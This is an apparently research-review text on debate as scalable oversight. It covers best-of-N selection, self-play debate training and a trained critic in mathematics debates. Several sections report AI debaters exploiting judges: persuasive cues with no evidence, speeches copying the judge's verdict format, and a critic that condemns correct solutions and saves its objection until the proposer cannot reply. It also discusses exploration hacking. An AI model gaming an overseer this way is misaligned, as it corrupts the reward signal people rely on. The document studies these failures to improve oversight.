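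For the human part, they suggest evidence from trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics. They note that results from mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, that people may have biases researchers don't know about, and that it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. Like other static tests, trial debates measure *A*(π₀) if the debaters have not trained against the judge, but the safety case depends on the judge's accuracy on the arguments that debaters make at equilibrium.

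Continued training in deployment places greater demands on the judge. It protects against the agent drifting away from the behaviour that the judge rewards, but it also keeps the judge under optimization pressure for as long as the agent is in use. If the agent finds a blind spot in the judge months after release, further training will reinforce the error.

The claim about equilibrium also rules out the hope that training will simply miss a judge's blind spot. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying some high-reward strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They therefore want "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. Nobody yet knows how to provide such guarantees robustly, but if a developer had them, they would also cover reward from the judge's mistakes. Buhl and colleagues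 note that more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes when the reward function is bad.

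## Picking the most persuasive of many samples

Best-of-*N* sampling is a milder way to optimize against a judge than training, because it changes no weights. A developer can raise *N* to optimize harder and measure how the judge's accuracy changes before starting a training run. Early debate experiments used best-of-*N* sampling to choose a debater's arguments for an assigned answer, and more recent work has used it to choose the answer.

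### Choosing arguments about a hidden story

In early 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used language models as debaters in the hidden-story experiment. The judge saw a question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, but not the story. Two copies of a model that had the full story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

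In each round, a debater drafted *N* arguments for its side. GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story either, read each draft next to a stock reply claiming that the other answer was better. The debater used the draft that led GPT-4-Turbo to give the debater's answer the highest probability. This selection needs no ground truth, so a developer could apply it to questions whose answers nobody can check. Best-of-16 moves a debater about 1.8 nats from its starting policy with each argument, by Gao and colleagues' formula.

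Khan and colleagues tested best-of-16 debaters and consultants on 47 questions. The human results come from 21 people, who made 953 judgments.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The people did not select the arguments, so their 88% shows that arguments chosen to persuade a model did not mislead human readers very often. The 76% is a different kind of result because GPT-4-Turbo judged arguments it had also chosen.

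To find out what persuasiveness does to a judge, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models, using different values of *N* and sometimes having the model revise its draft after a critique. They rated the debaters in a tournament with Elo, the chess rating system, and gave each one separate ratings for arguing the correct answer and for arguing the wrong one. Let Δ be the first rating minus the second. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the Elo formula predicts

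$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct side. If selection made a debater more persuasive by the same amount on both sides, Δ and the judge's accuracy would not change.

In the tournament, Δ grew with a debater's overall rating. On a separate set of 400 questions, judges were also more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The trend held for Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had played no part in the selection. With a single consultant, however, the judge became less accurate as *N* rose, and consultants became relatively better at arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve at the latter.

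Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, later criticized the consultancy result, saying in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that figure applies to the 54% in the table, the judge accepted roughly 94% of consultants with the correct answer and 86% of those with the wrong one. The judge's verdicts therefore gave little information about the correct answer even before selection, so the decline may show little about consultancy with a better judge. Michael said that the debate result held in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where the judge was calibrated and the debaters' weights had been updated.

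### How hard the selection pushed

Much of the range in ratings came from differences between the underlying models, and GPT-4-Turbo was generally the most persuasive. Selecting among samples from one model had a smaller effect. With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge, best-of-16 won 53% of its debates against best-of-4, and best-of-32 did no better than best-of-16. The correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy is therefore partly due to more capable models arguing better for the truth. But Khan and colleagues found the same pattern among debaters that used only best-of-*N* on GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 2.1, so differences in capability probably don't explain all of it.

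The researchers had also addressed several weaknesses in their model judges before the experiment began. The judges preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse, so the researchers rejected any argument outside a range of 70 to 150 words. Some judges changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped, so each judge ruled on both orders. With an early prompt, the judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, so the researchers rewrote the prompt until it gave them less. A policy in training could have exploited each of these weaknesses. The experiment therefore measured selection against a judge whose best-known weaknesses could no longer be exploited.

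When GPT-4-Base chose the arguments instead of GPT-4-Turbo, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debater's rating. This seems to contradict the idea that selection mainly finds arguments that exploit GPT-4-Turbo's own errors, because choosing with a different model should then have made the judge more accurate. However, GPT-4-Base strongly favoured answers in one position, so it may just have been worse at recognizing good arguments.

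The human judges' mistakes suggest why better debaters helped. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations. Picking the most persuasive sample could therefore help the honest side more, because the story contained more evidence for it to find. That advantage might shrink once the honest debater always picks the best passage.

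It also depends on the quotations being real. When the researchers removed the quotation system, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because a debater could invent a version of the story that supported its answer. In their earlier trials, debate rarely helped when no evidence was hidden from the judge. A GPT-4 judge with the same information as its GPT-4 debaters did worse than a single model answering alone on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Judging debates between stronger GPT-4 models didn't improve Claude 2's accuracy on tasks such as general-knowledge questions.

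The experiment also assigned the debaters their answers, with one copy always arguing for the correct answer. It shows that selecting arguments for persuasiveness need not make a judge less accurate. In training, though, a policy would choose its own answer, and the developer would want to know how often that answer is correct.

### Choosing answers with a game tree

Arcadia Alignment, a research organization, studied that question in 2026, using best-of-*N* as a substitute for debate training that takes less compute. Its scalable oversight team measured proposer accuracy, the share of selected answers that match the ground truth. Proposer accuracy can rise even if the judge's own accuracy doesn't, as long as the judge's scores are informative on average.

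The procedure builds a tree of possible debates for each question, then evaluates it from the leaves back to the root:

1. The proposer writes *N* solutions.
2. The critic writes *M* critiques of each solution.
3. The judge reads a solution with one of its critiques and predicts a one-word verdict, "yes" if the solution is correct and "no" if it isn't. The score at that leaf is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
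4. For each solution, best-of-*m* selection favours the critiques that give the *lowest* scores. The average score under this selection becomes the solution's value.
5. Best-of-*n* selection over the solutions favours those with the *highest* values.
6. A check that the judge doesn't see then determines how likely the selected solution is to be correct.

The small letters *n* and *m* set how strongly each player optimizes, and the capitals give the size of the pools. The researchers used pools of 50 solutions and 50 critiques per solution. They did not need to draw new samples for each setting, because the effect of best-of-*n* on a fixed pool has an exact formula. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest value) to *N* (highest), the probability of selecting the solution with rank *r* is

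$$P_n(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that none of the *n* draws ranks above *r*, and the second is the probability that all of them rank below it. In a pool of 50 solutions, best-of-10 selects the top one 18% of the time and best-of-20 selects it 33% of the time. The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed.

Consider an invented case with two solutions and three critiques of each.

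| | Score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, a proposer that picks the solution most persuasive to the judge picks the wrong one. Adding an unoptimized critic, whose critiques all count equally, puts the correct solution ahead. Optimizing the critic increases its lead but doesn't change which solution is picked.

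Unlike the selection method Khan and colleagues used, this procedure scores an argument by the replies it could actually receive instead of by a stock reply. It also differs by letting the proposer write any answer, including wrong answers that the model produces itself.

### When selection lowered accuracy

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as judge. The tasks were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F-Lean, which are proved in a formal language whose checker can verify the proofs. Because a tree with a rebuttal round takes about 52,500 debater calls and costs about $500 per question, the experiments covered only 28 questions across the three sets, 10 of them from LiveCodeBench. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but at most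 60% of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

On LiveCodeBench, as *n* rose from 1 to 20, selecting against the judge alone produced solutions that the judge accepted more readily but that were less often correct. On ARC-AGI-1, the same kind of selection against the same judge raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The result depends on whether the judge gives its highest scores to correct answers or to convincing wrong answers.

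Adding a critic, even an unoptimized one, lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and Lean, where Arcadia Alignment also reports judge exploitation. A rebuttal round, in which the proposer defended its solution against each critique, raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so the extra round helped the proposer persuade the judge of wrong proofs.

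Longer debates use more tokens, and models often do better when they can think for longer. So the researchers gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined, then had the judge assess its answers without a debate. The proposer's accuracy improved on all three sets. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking helped more on Lean. In two of the three sets, picking the answer that most persuaded the judge without a debate still reduced accuracy, even with the longer thinking budget.

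To check whether the results depended on their choice of questions, the researchers drew 30 more at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The general pattern was the same. They also let the LiveCodeBench judge reason before its verdict, estimating each score from eight attempts. This raised proposer accuracy when the judge worked alone and otherwise changed little, so part of the exploitability on LiveCodeBench came from requiring the judge to give its verdict in a single word.

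*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests judges that have no reference answer by applying best-of-*N* to 120 LiveCodeBench problems with 16 candidates each, which are still small samples.

### The critic that gained nothing from selection

Arcadia Alignment found no significant gain in proposer accuracy from optimizing the critic or the rebuttal. If debate works because opponents expose each other's errors, a critic that searches harder for errors should have helped. With rebuttals on LiveCodeBench, critic optimization looked mildly useful at higher values of *n*, but the 95% intervals were too wide to distinguish the effect from sampling noise. The noise grows with *m* because strong selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques. The data are compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

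The average also hides differences between questions. Accuracy rose with critic optimization on 5 of the 10 LiveCodeBench questions, because the selected critiques more often contained a numerical counterexample. It fell on another question, where the flawed program used a search method that can miss the minimum and even the most strongly selected critic could not produce an input on which the program failed.

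One successful critique was right that the proposer's formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge accepted it. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with several arms of equal length. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched its only sample. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weaker critique also arrived at 6 and conceded that the formula matched, leaving the judge's score at 0.59. The stronger, successful critique put the value at 4, and the score fell to 0. The true value is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and then an average of four more to reach the other.

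A confident miscalculation could work just as well against a correct solution. The critic was instructed to argue that every solution was wrong and never to concede, so some of its critiques of correct solutions must have contained invented flaws. Selecting the most damaging critique would then favour the most convincing invented flaw as well as the best counterexample. This may be one reason critic optimization had no clear effect overall, although the study did not test it. Sonnet 4.6 also worked without a hidden scratchpad, and it often raised several false objections before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment thinks this made the judge suspicious of the real ones.

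The comparison also gave the unoptimized critic an advantage it would not normally have in training. Its value for each solution is an average over all 50 critiques, which removes much of the random error in the judge's scores. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, a reader reported a follow-up analysis that separated this averaging from adversarial selection. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting the harshest critiques added very little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A training run that showed the judge only one critique per solution would lose the benefit of averaging, so its reward would be noisier than these results suggest.

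### What selection cannot find

Best-of-*n* can multiply the probability of any output by at most *n*. In the training run by Lyu and colleagues, where 5 of 76,800 answers matched a known flaw, best-of-20 could have raised that share to at most about 0.13%, so a test on a few dozen questions would almost certainly miss the flaw. Training compounds its effect because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. If an output begins at 0.5% and each of ten updates doubles its odds, it ends at 84%.

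Selection also treats every question separately. Suppose a proposer happens to write a phrase that makes the judge accept any program. Best-of-*n* will choose the program containing that phrase, but the proposer will be no more likely to write it for the next question. Training changes the weights used for every question, so a trick rewarded on one problem can become more common on all the others. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation, because reinforcement learning may favour what it calls "universal judge-hacking" behaviours. The opening brace that Lyu and colleagues' judge often accepted as an answer could spread in this way.

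The same restriction applies to honest improvement. If none of the 50 solutions to a question is correct, selection cannot produce a correct one, but a policy might learn to solve the question from training on others. This weakens Arcadia Alignment's claim that a protocol must succeed under best-of-*N* for reinforcement learning to work with it. A protocol could show no gain when selecting from a small pool and still provide a useful reward over a long training run.

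The researchers defend the method by noting that selection changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single training step would. They also expect the slope of the curve relating accuracy to win rate to carry over to training better than the final accuracy does, because Gao and colleagues found that selection and reinforcement learning follow similar curves, with reinforcement learning going further along them. It is unclear how well this holds with two players, since a trained critic would change along with the proposer. Some of the accuracy curves with a critic had begun to bend downward by best-of-20, which Arcadia Alignment reads as a possible early sign that stronger optimization would exploit the judge even when a critic is present.

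## Debaters trained by self-play on reading comprehension

In 2023 and 2024, two research groups went beyond selection and trained debaters for a judge's approval. Both used two-answer QuALITY questions about a story the judge couldn't see, and assigned each debater an answer to defend. Later work changed the task, the scale and the training method. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and let the policy give its own answers. The early experiments remain relevant, especially the 2024 one, which compared debate with consultancy after training and tested its debaters and consultants on a second judge.

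### A judge that trained alongside the debaters

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described the earlier project in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of a fine-tuned Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and a judge, also a version of Claude 2, compared them. The debater defending answer A received a reward equal to the judge's logit for A minus its logit for B, and the debater defending B received the negative of that number. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities.

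In initial experiments with a frozen judge, the debaters learned stylistic cues that swayed the judge. For example, they opened arguments for a wrong answer by conceding that the correct one might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer reading of the story supported their own. This opening contains no evidence about the story, so it is a simple case of judge exploitation.

Anthropic then trained the judge in parallel, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and the cues stopped being a problem. Radhakrishnan doesn't explain why. The judge may have learned from the correct labels that an opening used mainly for wrong answers was a sign of a wrong answer.

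On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, averaged over debaters of different strengths. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had become better at evaluating arguments. But for a given version of the judge, accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' Elo ratings. The improvement therefore seems to have come from training the judge rather than from better debaters.

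Training the judge required ground truth, which a developer won't have for the questions where debate is most needed. Radhakrishnan proposed training a judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and training debaters on a new task. But nothing would correct the judge on the new task if the debaters found another cue that swayed it. In a talk on the same project, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), the speaker worried that human judges may also have blind spots that persist however often they are corrected, and thought there was little good evidence on how serious this problem is.

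### Preparing a judge to stay frozen

NYU's Alignment Research Group looked for weaknesses in its judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and tried to remove them before the main training runs. Its preliminary report from July 2024 describes two additions to a speech that each raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. One restated the question and gave the speaker's answer as the correct one. The other copied the format of the judge's verdict and declared the speaker the winner.

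GPT-4-Turbo also gave badly calibrated probabilities and tended to agree with consultants. The poor calibration mattered because the researchers wanted to use the judge's confidence as the training reward. They fine-tuned the judge on verdicts and confidence levels that people had given in earlier studies, and its accuracy rose from 69% to 74%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The original judge had scored worse than a judge that always gives even odds, which would score 0.25.

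After fine-tuning, the two additions no longer raised the error rate. This test goes beyond static accuracy because it checks how the judge responds to outputs designed to fool it. However, it covers only the tricks the researchers tried, and a policy in training may find others.

### How the debaters trained

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the full experiment in September 2024, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with a context window long enough to fit a whole story. The judge was again a GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, and it stayed frozen while the debaters trained. In each debate, both sides gave opening speeches without seeing each other's, then gave second speeches after reading the openings.

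The debater first learned from 2,574 speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo debaters in earlier studies. It then trained on debates against itself:

1. One of the two sides wrote two versions of its opening speech, and then two versions of its second speech after each opening. This produced four transcripts.
2. The judge read each transcript and gave a probability that this side was defending the correct answer.
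3. The reward for a speech was the judge's probability, averaged over the transcripts that contained the speech.
4. A modified form of DPO raised the probability of the better speech in each pair.

Ordinary DPO uses only which of the two speeches was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches earned rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁, the training target for the probability that the first is better was

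$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_0 - r_1)}}$$

The target is 80% with rewards of 0.80 and 0.60 but only 53% with rewards of 0.62 and 0.60, so small differences in the judge's confidence have little influence. Debaters trained this way beat those trained with ordinary DPO.

The researchers trained a consultant by the same method, again assigning it the correct answer half the time. They used this one consultant in three tests. In single consultancy, the judge read speeches for one answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluated a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the results. In double consultancy, the judge read the speeches for both answers together, but neither consultant had seen the other's speeches.

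These baselines separate several possible advantages of debate. Ensembled consultancy gives the judge evidence for both sides, double consultancy also lets the judge compare the two sides directly, and debate adds replies between the debaters and training against an opponent.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, all questions | Judge accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 57% |
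| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 59% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 62% |
| Debate | 77% | 66% |

The figures are averages over versions of the models saved at different points in training. A question counts as hard if the debater, before DPO, preferred to defend the wrong answer. Most of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy also appears in double consultancy, where the two consultants don't reply to each other.

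### What happened to the judge's accuracy

Training made the debater much more persuasive. Before DPO, it won 31% of its debates against the average debater in a sample of versions saved during training. The fully trained debater won 67% against the same average debater and 82.5% against the version it had started from. Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefited from having the easier answer to defend.

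The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. On 433 test questions, its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the one before DPO (p < 10⁻⁶), so its exploitability under this amount of training was negative. The gain is small, but the judge never trained on these debaters' transcripts and the debaters had no access to correct answers. The trend held for both easy and hard questions.

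For consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues found no relationship between the consultant's skill and the judge's accuracy. This might suggest that training a consultant did the judge no harm, but accuracy hides a change in its errors. Let *a* be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

$$\text{consultant's win rate} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

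The consultant's win rate rose from 36% to about 50% during training. If the judge's accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the rate at which it accepted the consultant's answer rose from 54% to 68% when that answer was correct and from 18% to 32% when it was wrong. Accepting more wrong answers would not have lowered the judge's accuracy, because it also accepted more correct ones.

Some of this shift probably corrected an earlier bias. Consultants were right half the time, but the judge had believed them in only 36% of cases, so it was too sceptical. Arnesen and colleagues suspect it was too sceptical because it had learned from consultants who were people or GPT-4-Turbo, and an 8B model's speeches looked different. Even so, a developer who used these verdicts as a reward would reward wrong answers almost twice as often by the end as at the start.

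### Replies or training?

Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that their judge was influenced by opponents exposing false claims, which is the usual argument for debate. The judge was as accurate after debates with one speech per side, where no reply is possible, as after debates with two.

A separate experiment with one-speech debates is a better test of whether training against an opponent helps. With only one speech per side, the judge reads two speeches written independently in both debate and double consultancy, so the two differ only in how the speakers were trained. The debater was trained to beat a competing speech, while the consultant was trained to be convincing alone. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and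 the difference was significant for all but the final consultant. Competition during training therefore seems to have produced more useful speeches, even though the speakers never answered each other.

The group did not find this benefit in its preliminary report. In the one-speech experiments, debate and double consultancy gave the judge equivalent accuracy (p = 0.38). But those results pooled several kinds of models, only some of them trained with DPO, so they are a weaker test of the effect of training.

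Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, later optimized debaters on QuALITY by changing only their prompts. They ran tournaments between prompts, discarded the half with the lowest Elo ratings, and had a model write new prompts based on the survivors. In a run with a 7B model and 10 questions, a prompt's rating correlated strongly (r = 0.89) with the judge's accuracy on held-out questions. Part of this correlation may come from a category of prompts that the researchers deliberately kept bad for comparison. In a run with 100 questions, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 generations. Judge accuracy can therefore rise overall even as debaters gain more from deception.

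### What the debaters and consultants learned

The speeches suggest why the two kinds of training had different effects. The debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words after DPO than before. The judge can't read the story, and a program marks which quotations are real, so more quotations usually give the judge more evidence.

The consultant, by contrast, used 70% fewer quoted words, although this trend was barely significant because the amounts varied so much. It also became more repetitive. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first, even though it was instructed to present new material. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims are easier to notice when the judge can compare them with a well-supported speech for the other answer. A judge hearing a consultant has no such speech for comparison, so training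 can reward repetition.

A debater might also learn to exploit a judge by filling its speeches with real but irrelevant quotations that impress the judge. In the preliminary report, the DPO-trained debaters quoted more, but GPT-4 was only slightly better at working out from the quotations alone which answer a speech was defending. Counting quoted words therefore can't show whether a debater has learned to choose better evidence.

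### Testing with a second judge

To distinguish better arguments from tricks, Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in the training. If a debater wins more often because it has learned to find the passage that settles a question, most competent judges should find it more convincing, whereas a learned phrase that happens to influence the training judge should not have the same effect on a judge without that weakness.

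| | Debater | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before DPO | 31% | 36% |
| Win rate after DPO | 67% | about 50% |
| Correlation between the two judges' win rates | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The debater's win rate measures success against other debaters, while the consultant's measures how often the judge believed it. The correlations compare how often the two judges favoured each saved version of a model. The judges agreed almost perfectly about which debaters were more persuasive, but much less about the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues take this as evidence that debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learned what worked on one particular judge.

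This test needs no ground truth, so a developer could apply it to questions whose answers nobody knows. The developer would keep one judge out of training and check whether its verdicts improve along with the reward. A growing gap between that judge and the one used in training would be a warning of exploitation.

Agreement between the judges is less informative. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer and may share weaknesses, so a trick that works on both would look like a better argument. The test also measures persuasiveness rather than truth. A debater that became better at inventing plausible readings of real quotations could convince both judges of more wrong answers. For debate, the rise in accuracy is evidence against this, but a developer without ground truth couldn't measure accuracy.

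The low correlation for consultants could have other causes. Their win rates changed less over training than the debaters' did, and the same random variation lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. GPT-4o had also not been fine-tuned to resist one-sided arguments. Before its own fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time. If GPT-4o has a similar tendency, it might agree with most consultants whether or not they had improved. The increased repetition makes exploitation plausible, but a stronger test would use a second judge with the same fine-tuning and compare how often each judge accepts wrong answers.

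### How far the result extends

The training put only modest pressure on the judge. It had two rounds, each using speeches about 1,252 questions, for a total of roughly 20,000 judged debates. Only the second round collected speeches from a debater that had already trained for the judge's approval. If the final debater had just begun to use a successful trick, there was no later round to reinforce it.

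Arnesen and colleagues see signs that more training would raise judge accuracy further. The upward trend is weak evidence for this, because the gold score that Gao and colleagues measured also rose at first and fell only under stronger optimization. Arnesen and colleagues also do not rule out that stronger models will learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments.

The debater was also a much weaker model than the judge, with access to the story as its only advantage, which is the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. NYU's Alignment Research Group had informally tried weaker judges, including GPT-3.5, and found them little better than chance. An 8B debater may have been unable to find arguments that exploit a GPT-4-level judge, whereas a more capable debater might find them quickly. Because the researchers trained against a single judge, the results also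 don't show whether a different judge would have been as hard to exploit.

Because sides are assigned, judge accuracy also doesn't show whether training improved the model's own answers. The two speeches that DPO compares always defend the same answer, so training teaches the model to argue better for whichever answer it receives and doesn't directly reward it for choosing the correct one. Before DPO, the debater preferred to defend the correct answer on 66% of questions. The judge was right more often than that after reading debates, which is encouraging for using debate to answer questions.

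Michael acknowledged this gap in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying that existing results showed supervisors could become more accurate, but that the aim is to train more accurate models. A model that chooses its own answers can also earn reward by choosing a wrong answer that is easier to defend than the right one, which these debaters could not do.

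## A trained critic that persuades the judge to reject correct answers

In 2026, Wells and colleagues let the model being trained choose its own answers to competition mathematics problems, which allowed them to measure whether debate training improved those answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites their experiment as showing that training with a weaker judge raised accuracy and that the debaters also learned to hack the judge. In one run, the proposer's solutions became more accurate while the judge's verdicts on them became much less accurate. The critic exploited the judge by persuading it to reject correct solutions.

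### Propose, critique, decide

The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the judge was the smaller and weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In a second set of runs, the Qwen model was also the judge. The judge could see the whole problem, and its weights were not updated during training.

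The researchers found it hard to get useful disagreement when both debaters could offer an answer. The two often arrived at essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. The main experiments therefore used a protocol called propose-critique-decide, in which only one side offers a solution. The four-turn version works as follows:

1. The proposer reasons privately and writes a solution.
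2. The critic reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The proposer replies to the critique.
4. The critic makes a final statement.
5. The judge rules on the solution, and whatever one player gains from the ruling the other loses.

The two-turn version goes straight from the first critique to the ruling.

Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. The algorithm calculated advantages as GRPO does, but separately for the proposer and the critic and without dividing by the standard deviation. The researchers estimated that a 100-step run cost about $250.

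The researchers compared debate with two methods that train only a proposer. In consultancy, the judge rules on the solution without hearing a critic. They expected this to give a lower bound on performance, because a weak judge would give noisy rewards and the proposer might learn to exploit the judge's biases. In RLVR, the reward comes directly from the known answer, so they expected it to give an upper bound.

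### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the methods did not clearly differ. That judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so it was unlikely to reward wrong answers even under consultancy.

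The Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps of the four-turn run, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. By step 50, it had judged about 25,600 debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by contrast, the judge became more accurate over a run of roughly 20,000 debates, but the debaters in that run had to defend assigned answers and neither had the last word.

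The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions as the four-turn run went on, though the change was slower and less extreme. Its near-perfect accuracy before training delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it. A tester who saw only transcripts from the untrained debaters would have found almost nothing wrong with this judge.

The researchers had tested untrained debaters extensively, adjusting the prompts for the debaters and the judge until the proposer's reward correlated well with its accuracy. They point out that such tests show only how training will behave at its starting point, which is set by the prompts and initial weights. The outcome of training depends on the order of turns and the rule for assigning rewards. They expect the prompts to matter less as training gets longer.

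### What the critic learned to do

The researchers read transcripts to find out why the judge had changed its verdicts. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or inadequate whether or not it contained an error. The researchers call this the spurious-critique strategy, and the Llama judge seemed unable to resist it.

In the four-turn version, which added turns so that the proposer could defend its solution, the critic also learned to hold back its objection until its final statement. Its first critique described the solution as apparently correct, so the proposer had nothing to rebut in its only reply. The critic's final statement then called the solution wrong, when the proposer could no longer respond.

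The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied were untrained and free to agree with the proposer. Where debate helped, these critics barely changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. Elasky and colleagues regarded false rejection as the less harmful error, which makes sense for training the proposer. But training rewards the critic for each false rejection, so the attacks that cause false rejections become more common.

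### Why the proposer could still improve

Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer had an incentive to give its best solution even when the judge would probably reject it. The training algorithm grades each attempt against other attempts at the same question, so the proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often.

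In a hypothetical example, six of the proposer's eight attempts at a question are correct. The judge gives a reward of 1 for each solution it accepts and 0 for each it rejects.

| | Mild critic | Harsh critic | Overwhelming critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a correct solution | 90% | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of accepting a wrong solution | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 55% | 28% |
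| Average reward in the group | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Average advantage of a correct solution | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Average advantage of a wrong solution | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| Chance that all eight verdicts are the same | 13% | 5% | 78% |

The harsh critic lowers the judge's accuracy by 25 points but doesn't change the average advantages. In both cases a correct solution is 40 points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, and the proposer learns from this difference. The overwhelming critic nearly eliminates the difference. The judge rejects all eight solutions in 78% of groups, so the proposer learns nothing from that question.

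Improvement by the proposer can itself reduce the judge's accuracy. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a correct one, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

$$\text{judge accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If *a* and *b* stay fixed, each one-point rise in *p* changes the judge's accuracy by *a* + *b* − 1 points. With the harsh critic, that change is −0.6 points, so the judge's accuracy falls from 55% to 46% if the proposer improves from 75% to 90% correct. A judge that rejects nearly everything is right only when the solution is wrong, which happens less often as the proposer improves.

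Exploitability, defined earlier as a drop in the judge's accuracy, was therefore large in the four-turn run even though the policy's answers improved. The two measures would agree more closely if the proposer were exploiting the judge, because each extra error would then reward a wrong answer.

None of this guarantees that the judge will still rank correct solutions above wrong ones. A critic's attack might work equally well on both, leaving the proposer only noise to learn from. If it worked better on correct solutions, for example because the proposer defends its wrong ones more confidently, training would lower proposer accuracy. The observed rise in accuracy suggests that correct solutions still did better on average, perhaps because a harsh critique is more damaging when it also points to a real error.

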